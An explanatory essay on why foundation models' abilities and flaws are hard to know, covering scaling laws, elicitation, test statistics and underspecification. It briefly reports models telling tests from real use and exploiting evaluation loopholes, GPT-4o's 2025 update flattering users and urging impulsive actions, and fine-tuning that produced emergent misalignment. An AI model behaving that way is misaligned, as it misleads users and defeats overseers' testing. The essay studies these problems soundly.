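# Uncertainty about large AI models, and the risk of building many applications on the same few

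## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. More than a hundred researchers and students from Stanford University wrote the report. They expected large benefits from such models but warned that nobody fully knows what the models can do or where they fail, so it is risky to build a great many applications on a few of them.

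### How one model comes to serve thousands of applications

A foundation model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Programmers set a training task and let an algorithm gradually adjust the weights to reduce errors, rather than writing the model's behaviour themselves. Usually the task is to predict a missing piece of the data, such as a hidden word in a sentence or the next word of a text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the data already contain the right answers. Nobody has to label examples by hand, so training can use text on the scale of the public internet. Predicting words across court rulings, recipes and computer code requires a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge, and the network learns both during training.

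According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage, pre-training, can take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using worked examples and rewards for good answers.

Adaptation turns a foundation model into an application, meaning a product or system with a particular use. The cheapest method is prompting, in which a developer writes instructions in ordinary language without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as radiological images. A developer can also keep the weights fixed and train a small layer on top, which learns to turn the model's internal representation of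 an input into an output such as yes or no. Most applications then add filters, fixed rules and connections to other software.

The first of these stages, pre-training, is the only one an ordinary firm can't afford. A bank can write a prompt in an afternoon and send its customers' questions over the internet to a model that another company runs, and thousands of other firms can do the same with the same model. The name "foundation model" refers to reuse on this scale. It also suggests something that comes first, is unfinished by itself, and may turn out to be shaky. Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who both worked on the 2021 report, explains that the Stanford group chose "foundation" after weeks of debate and a tournament between rival names.

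### Emergence and homogenisation

Bommasani and colleagues describe the recent history of AI in terms of emergence and homogenisation. Emergence is behaviour that arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. Homogenisation happens when many applications come to rely on the same few models, data or methods. In their account, each of the last three waves of AI brought more of both.

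Machine learning spread through AI in the 1990s. Programmers had previously specified how a system should solve its task, but now a learning algorithm inferred this from examples. One generic algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve a wide range of applications, so the algorithm was the first thing applications shared. For difficult inputs like sentences and photographs, experts still had to do much of the work by hand, writing special code to convert raw words or pixels into features the algorithm could use.

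Deep learning removed most of that handwork from about 2010. Networks learned features directly from raw pixels, and the same architecture worked for many problems. Developers now shared the design of the network, though each still trained a separate one.

With foundation models, from the end of 2018, developers began to share the trained network itself. The shift began with BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. Before 2019, self-supervised language models were one research topic among several, but soon afterwards nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of BERT or a handful of similar models. Larger models also showed new abilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, and users found that they could give it a new task by describing the task in a prompt. Nobody had specifically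 trained for or expected this ability, which is called in-context learning.

The report's examples of current models in 2021 were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP (a model trained on pairs of images and text), all of which are now dated. By September 2026, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week and 2.5 million businesses were using OpenAI's products, according to company figures in Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

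The Stanford authors had good reasons to welcome some of this sharing. An improvement to one foundation model can reach every application built on it, and fields with little data of their own, such as parts of medicine and law, could benefit greatly. Bommasani and Liang add that developers can concentrate their work on robustness and bias in a few models and spread its cost over all the applications, much as a society does with infrastructure.

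"Emergence" has a second meaning in writing on AI, and confusing the two makes the argument look weaker than it is. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. This definition implies sharp jumps in ability as models grow, and researchers dispute how common such jumps are. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish this usage from the broader one, in which an ability is emergent if developers did not explicitly train for it. The 2021 argument relies only on the broader sense, because an ability that grew smoothly from one model to the next can still come as a surprise if nobody thought to test for it.

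### The argument in four premises

The report's central claim on the subject, by Bommasani and colleagues, is that because emergence creates uncertainty, "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business".

1. The behaviour of a foundation model emerges from training, and emergent behaviour is hard to inspect.
2. Its capabilities and flaws therefore remain uncertain, even to its developers.
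3. Applications inherit the flaws of the foundation model they rest on.
4. Where many applications rest on one model, a single unknown flaw can therefore strike many of them at once.

The first premise is not true by definition. In physics an emergent property usually makes a system easier to handle. Krakauer and colleagues point out that engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics because a simpler description holds at the scale of girders. They would reserve the word "emergence" for networks that have formed simplified internal representations of this kind. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that a sharp jump in test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in that older sense. So emergent behaviour is hard to inspect only while nobody has found the simpler description of the network that produces it. A method that reliably found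 flaws deliberately planted in a model's weights would weaken the premise a great deal, while repeated failure to find them would support it. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the available tools for interpreting and verifying models rest on assumptions and seldom perform competitively in practice, which favours the premise for now.

The step to the second premise needs more support, because thorough testing could remove the uncertainty about a model that nobody can inspect. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism they understand poorly, because trials have shown what the drugs do. The premise holds only if testing also leaves serious gaps, and some evidence suggests that it does. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. Discovering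 abilities or faults long after a model's release would further support the premise. The premise would be weaker if developers could forecast a model's behaviour before training it, or if their tests caught nearly everything that users later reported. A rise in average performance is little evidence either way, since a model can fail less often than its predecessor while it remains just as unclear where it will fail.

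The 2021 report is not entirely consistent about whether adapted models inherit flaws. It says that all adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw, but a few pages later it allows that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if the application takes suitable precautions. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) supports the more cautious view with experiments. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation. Adding a small layer on top of a fixed model gave more uniform failures than fine-tuning did. Inheritance therefore seems to be a matter of degree. The premise that adapted models inherit flaws would gain support if the same defect appeared in unrelated applications of one model but not in applications of other models. It would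 mostly fail if ordinary adaptation regularly removed defects or replaced them with different ones in each application.

### Shared models and shared outcomes

The fourth premise connects the others to the market by stating that many applications do rest on few models. It is also ambiguous. Blodgett and Madaio (2021) noted in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* that the Stanford report uses "homogenization" in two senses. In the opening section it means the spread of the same models and approaches, and in the fifth section it means that people then experience the same outcomes.

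A separate word helps with the first. Monoculture is the state in which many decision-makers use the same or closely similar models. The original definition, which the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave in 2021, covered only decision-makers who all rely on exactly the same algorithm; Bommasani and colleagues widened it in 2022 to systems of similar construction. For the second they proposed a measure. Suppose that *k* systems each judge the same people, and that system *i* fails a share *fᵢ* of them. Then

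H = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) ÷ (*f₁* × *f₂* × … × *fₖ*).

The denominator is the share of people every system would fail if the systems erred independently, so an H above 1 means that more people are failed by every system than independent errors would produce. Suppose three employers use screening software that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of applicants. If the errors are independent, all three employers wrongly reject one applicant in a thousand. If they use the same software with the same criteria, all three wrongly reject one in ten, and H is 100.

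Neither kind of homogenisation guarantees the other. Human recruiters with the same prejudice can reject the same people without sharing any software, and firms that adapt one model in different ways may reject different people. The largest body of field data so far on whether monoculture produces uniform outcomes comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which other scholars sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, regardless of whether the firms used algorithms. In that experiment, the rate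 of universal rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

This supports the step from monoculture to bunched outcomes. It is less direct evidence about foundation models, because the vendor trained a separate small classifier for most positions, using applicants' scores in online games, and because a negative recommendation is not always a mistake. The fourth premise would be stronger if applications of one foundation model failed together more often than applications of different ones, and weaker if their failures were scattered. It is also possible that models from different developers fail on the same cases. The danger would then be real, but spreading applications over several models would do little to reduce it.

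Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that relying on the same few models matters as much as critics suppose. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Sharing one mainly changes who those people are. The comparison with a single crop that one disease can wipe out does not carry over to such cases without further argument. Their reasoning is sound where places are limited, as in hiring, lending and university admissions, but it does not apply to a programming assistant that writes the same security hole into thousands of products, because nothing fixes the number of holes in advance.

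That second kind of case is closer to what most worries governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses it under single points of failure, lists finance and healthcare among the exposed sectors, and notes that little research exists on predicting or mitigating such failures. Even in these cases, the four premises show only that many applications can fail together. An argument for caution also needs the premise that a hundred failures on one day do more harm than the same hundred spread over several years. This is easy to believe of hospitals that normally take in each other's patients, but less easy to believe of a hundred unconnected shopping sites.

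## Why a model's abilities are hard to know in advance

The second premise of the Stanford argument is that even a model's developers remain uncertain about its capabilities. Before a company commits hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run, its researchers can forecast rather well how accurately the finished model will predict text, because that accuracy follows one of the most dependable regularities in machine learning. They are much worse at forecasting what the model will then be able to do.

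### Why loss is predictable and abilities are not

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 1 means a loss of zero and a probability of 1 in 100 means a loss of about 4.6. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text that the developers kept out of training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the network's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

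Loss falls in a regular way as networks and datasets grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the formula that most researchers use, which in simpler letters is

L = E + A/*p*ᵃ + B/*d*ᵇ

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* the amount of training data, and researchers estimate the other five numbers from experiments. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited network with unlimited data, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The other two terms shrink as the parameters and data increase. If *a* were 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters would halve the second term. Researchers can fit the formula to small, cheap networks and then calculate the loss of a large one, but the fitting requires care. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried only four combinations of training settings for each size of network, the pattern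 did not appear, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

However, loss is an average over every kind of text, and a particular ability usually matters for very little of that text. Suppose that the answers to sums make up one token in a million. If a network raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1, its loss on those tokens falls by 6.9, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000069, too little to see on a graph. Loss can therefore decline smoothly while abilities appear in any order, some gradually and some all at once.

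### Sharp jumps and the dispute over the metric

In 2020, GPT-3's unexpected in-context learning showed that a model's abilities are hard to know in advance. A user could put three English words and their French translations in a prompt, and the model would continue the pattern.

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), Jacob Steinhardt argued that the Stanford report had picked the right themes but had not followed them to their conclusion. Steinhardt defined emergence as a change in kind that comes from a change in quantity, as when ice melts as it warms, and noted that such changes often happen quickly once a threshold is passed. Arithmetic, for example, appeared in GPT-3 over only a thirtyfold increase in model size. Steinhardt concluded that developers should expect new behaviours routinely, and some of them suddenly, including hacking and deceiving users.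 Steinhardt estimated that a new capability took between six months and five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often need years or decades to respond.

Later evidence supports the forecast about hacking. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has used AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) to find security holes in the Firefox browser. The separate claim that such abilities arrive suddenly is more contested.

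Early evidence seemed to show that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 definition of emergent abilities implies sharp jumps, collected tasks on which every model below a certain size scored at or near the level of guessing, while larger models did far better. A researcher who had only the small models would have seen no sign of the improvement to come. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

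Suppose a test marks a ten-token answer right only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model with accuracy *q* on each token gets the whole answer right with probability *q*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each token | Share of whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Accuracy on each token rises by about a quarter from the first row to the last, while the test score rises eightfold. The distortion is worse at lower accuracies. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets one answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of a hundred questions, and its developers might conclude that it had no ability. If they gave partial credit instead, they would see steady improvement.

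A sudden jump in a test score is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside the network. Someone tracking per-token accuracy in smaller models could have predicted many of these jumps, but not all of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics.

Changing the metric also does little for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. If one digit of a ten-digit account number is wrong, the money goes to the wrong place, so for a payments application the ability really does appear somewhere between the first and last rows of the table. The more lenient metric also helps only forecasters who already have the task in mind, and nobody had in-context learning in mind before GPT-3.

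### How many tasks scale reliably

Lourie, Hu and Cho tried to count how often language models' progress on a task is irregular. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, in which Samir Gadre and colleagues had trained models on several collections of text. On 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, the score followed loss simply enough that a line fitted to weak models could be extended to strong ones. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped late, scattered too widely to fit, or showed no trend.

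Seemingly harmless choices could also reverse a result. On CoQA, a test in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage, which of two collections of training text looked better depended on whether the researchers calculated loss on web pages or on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both groups had used, and found visibly different patterns on three. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved along a clean curve, while the other's improved and then got worse.

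The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of tasks and one set of models, and is not a fixed share of everything a model can do. Some of the irregularity comes from how performance is measured. In one of the two groups' results, a test of yes-or-no questions seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques may eventually make such forecasts routine, as they did for training neural networks. For now, developers have to check that performance on a task follows a trend before they extrapolate from it.

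Forecasts get better when researchers predict how high a score the most successful developers will reach with a given amount of computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of computation used in pre-training, they estimated a ceiling that only 2 per cent of models should exceed. On four of six benchmarks, a ceiling fitted to one period remained accurate in the next, with the share of newer models above it staying within two percentage points of the target. In mathematics, the ceiling for the same amount of computation kept rising.

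This is predictive power, and it is some evidence against the second premise. But it covers only abilities for which someone has already written a test and collected scores from many models, and even among those it failed to predict mathematical ability.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Researchers may be able to track a model's abilities together even if they can't forecast each one separately. In 2025 Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when they differ in size, design and training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues named this the perplexity-capability correspondence and relied on it in their 2026 work without retesting it. They add that it holds even for abilities that are hard to predict.

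The correspondence is useful to anyone who has already examined one model at a given loss, since a second model with the same data and loss should have few unexpected abilities. It is much less useful for the first model to reach a lower loss than any before it. Its developers can expect it to be more capable than the last one, but they don't know at what. When OpenAI published the loss of its successive models in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

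OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures to argue that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree on common limits based partly on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the next stage, in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Much recent progress has come from that stage.

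Kaplan's examples are OpenAI models, with figures reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a combined measure of many abilities, while o1, which OpenAI trained to reason through a problem before answering, scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it more capable, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which scores 22 points higher at roughly equal loss, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also objects that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

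Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress in capability loss leaves out. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75. Tracking only the loss would therefore have missed about half of the improvement. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. OpenAI's own curve suggests that the share there was even larger for a time. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve quickly again.

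This is consistent with the correspondence that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, which compares models trained on the same data by their pretraining loss. Applications, however, are built on finished models from companies that use different data and tokenise text differently. Pachocki concedes several of these difficulties in his post. The difficulties that Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* include the unknown floor, E in the formula above, and the gap between a perplexity figure and any evaluation that someone could act on. For example, knowing that a model's loss has fallen by 0.05 is of very little use to a hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records.

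### What a test can establish

The hospital would have to test the finished model, but the result would depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools or extra training. Solving a problem shows that the model can solve it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers asked badly. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore only as reliable as the testers' attempts to get the model to do it. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes it as widely accepted in the field that tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, and gives weak elicitation as the usual explanation.

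Many failures have little to do with the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that meet a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software), exceed a website's limit on requests or get stuck on a badly made button. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nobody steps in to help, so each of these counts as a failure. The researchers therefore separate a model's average performance, which needs a large sample to measure, from the best it can do with ample resources. Its best performance gives better early warning, because abilities that appear today only under favourable conditions may soon be common.

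Testing what a model can do is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on having an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, which it needed because it had lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The programming cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which its agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Such experiments are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so most published scores come from cheaper and weaker attempts.

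Even a lower bound on a model's abilities requires a test that its training hasn't contaminated. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmark questions often leak into training data, and that developers can train on tasks that closely resemble those in the test. A high score is then weaker evidence of ability than it seems. A single success in an expensive demonstration shows that a model can do a task, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed for an ordinary user.

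The size of the gap between weak and strong elicitation depends on what is being compared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. When METR replaced its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in the old and new set-ups. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old set-up and 6.0 in the new, and o3's was 94 minutes in the old and 78 in the new. Both models scored significantly higher in the old set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 in the new one, though that difference could be chance. Experienced evaluators built both set-ups and meant neither to be weak, so two competent attempts can be expected to differ by roughly this much. The difference was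 smaller on METR's newer collection of tasks, where o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in the old set-up and 119 in the new.

Comparisons with careless attempts to elicit a model's abilities show larger gaps, but on weaker evidence. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used public scores from a software-repair benchmark to estimate how much of its score a model keeps when testers leave something out. The estimate was 53 per cent without a good scaffold, the software that divides a task into steps and returns the results to the model, and 69 per cent without tools. Each comparison also switched models, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, so the figures include the effect of using a weaker model and probably exaggerate the effect of poor elicitation.

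Extra training can matter as much as tools. Zhang and colleagues compared models fresh from pre-training with the best performance developers reached after further training. The pre-trained models were already close to that level on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following precise instructions. It is unclear how much of the difference came from abilities the models already had and how much from abilities the later training added. The same is true of the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, because in either case testing the model before the extra training would have underestimated what others could later get it to do.

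People who rely on published research are even further behind. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. For the 12,668 they could place on a common scale of capability, they compared the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. Part of this gap may come from estimated test dates, since it was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that report when the tests took place. Roughly half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21 per cent disclose whether reasoning was switched on. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be reading about a small, old model tested with reasoning switched off.

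### When models outgrow the tests

All of this assumes that there are hard enough tasks to test models on, and by January 2026 METR was running short of them. It had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a skilled person eight hours or more, but the newest models still failed relatively few. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The results also depended on which tasks METR chose. After the update, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR could say only that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed "at least" 16 hours. According to a text that 53AI published, this was near the limit of what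 METR could measure without new tasks.

METR reported on a harder collection of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's January figures, the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which makes it roughly seven times as long after a year. At that pace, an evaluator whose longest tasks take a person two working days would need tasks of nearly three working weeks a year later, and several skilled people willing to attempt each one.

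Length is the easier part of the problem, because evaluators can at least check the answers to long tasks automatically. Developers can use the same checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is why abilities in programming and mathematics have grown so fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found that progress had sped up mainly in those two fields and may not have sped up elsewhere. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

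A long time horizon on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to the work that an application will do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is loose, because the companies' everyday work differs from METR's tasks in much more than length, and because the horizons were projected rather than measured. Still, an error of that size overstates what a model can do, whereas weak elicitation understates it, and a buyer with only a benchmark score cannot tell which error is larger for the job in hand.

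More careful testing would reduce the uncertainty about how well a model does work that an expert can mark in an afternoon. But for a task such as choosing a new research direction, it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model.

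## Why flaws survive testing and inspection

Even a developer that knows a model's abilities well can miss its flaws. A single success proves an ability, but no finite number of tests can prove that a model will never write a dangerous program. Some flaws are too rare to turn up in as many tests as a developer could run. Others are common, but nobody looks for them. Sometimes testers notice a flaw, but the company misjudges how serious it is and releases the model anyway. More tests of the same kind help only with the rare flaws.

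### How little a clean record rules out

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction *r* of its uses, and that testers try it on *n* cases picked at random from those uses. Each case goes well with probability 1 − *r*, so all *n* go well with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5 per cent:

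(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

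The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but testers cannot tell that from a clean record alone. A billion uses is also not many for a popular model. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so it passes that number within a week even if each person asks only one question. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three billion tests without a failure, or three for every use.

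If a flaw appears once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. But the flaw would appear about 10,000 times in a billion uses.

Developers can generate millions of test questions, but they usually rely on another model to mark the answers. If the marking model detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, for which the bound is 6 per cent. And once developers have adjusted a model until it passes a set of tests, those tests are no longer a random sample, so the formula doesn't apply.

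The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations run to more than a hundred messages, that the model fails in a tenth of these, and that every test is shorter. The model could then pass all 10,000 tests and still fail a million times in a billion conversations, more than three times the apparent bound. If the testers had sampled real conversations, about a hundred of the 10,000 would have been long and about ten of those would have failed. A small sample of real use can therefore reveal more than a much larger set of invented questions. Before release, though, there is no real use of the new model to sample, and some users will later search for inputs that make it fail.

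### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models that do equally well on a test often behave differently elsewhere, which makes the gap between tests and use matter more. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples that the developers set aside for testing and that are of the same kind as the training data. The term comes from problems with too little information to fix a single answer, such as the equation *x* + *y* = 10. Someone who checks only the sum cannot tell *x* = 5, *y* = 5 from *x* = 9, *y* = 1, and the difference appears only when somebody needs *x* by itself.

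Researchers already knew of a different problem, in which the training data contain a misleading pattern. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues reported that a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The marks did help to predict cancer in the training images, so training any model to do well on those images would tend to make it use them. If that were the only problem, two models trained in the same way would have the same defects.

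D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models scored almost equally on data held out from training. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which check specific behaviour that ordinary test scores don't cover. One kind compares performance between groups, such as people with different skin types. Another changes the data in a known way, for example by adding noise to photographs, and a third alters one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, the models performed differently from one another on these tests.

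This is compatible with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, because two models can have equal average ability at a task while failing on different inputs. The size of the effect in today's foundation models is less clear. The 2020 experiments were on models that assign a label or a prediction to an input, and today's models learn from far more data, which should rule out some of the bad solutions. But developers cannot afford to train a leading model fifty times and compare the results, so they usually release the one they have, with whatever untested behaviour its training produced.

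The study's results also suggest that developers can require the behaviour they want without losing accuracy on the ordinary test, since some of the equally accurate models already have it. But to choose such a model, they first have to know which behaviour to test for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI failed to test an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for sycophancy. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

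The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several weighted rewards, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

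The updated model then went through the company's usual review. It did well on automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and company researchers were working on related problems, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

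After talking to the model at length, some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI quickly removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. The flawed version was in wide use for about four days. That time was short partly because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and partly because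 users easily notice flattery.

Sycophancy was common enough in ordinary conversations that a test of a few hundred answers could have found it if somebody had marked them for it. A larger A/B test might have made matters worse, because more users would have said they liked the model. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the company had just begun to use as a reward in training, so it could not reveal that this feedback was misleading. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as answers that exploit quirks in human evaluators to look better without being better.

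The testers' impressions are harder to judge. They proved right, but OpenAI has not said how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well. A company that held back every model that felt slightly off might release very few. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its review and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The new tests should catch this flaw if it returns. The promise to take vague warnings more seriously matters more for flaws that nobody has named yet.

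### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The GPT-4o update changed the behaviour that its new reward concerned, which was how the model responds to users. But in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found, by accident, that fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They took models that had already been through safety training and fine-tuned them on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

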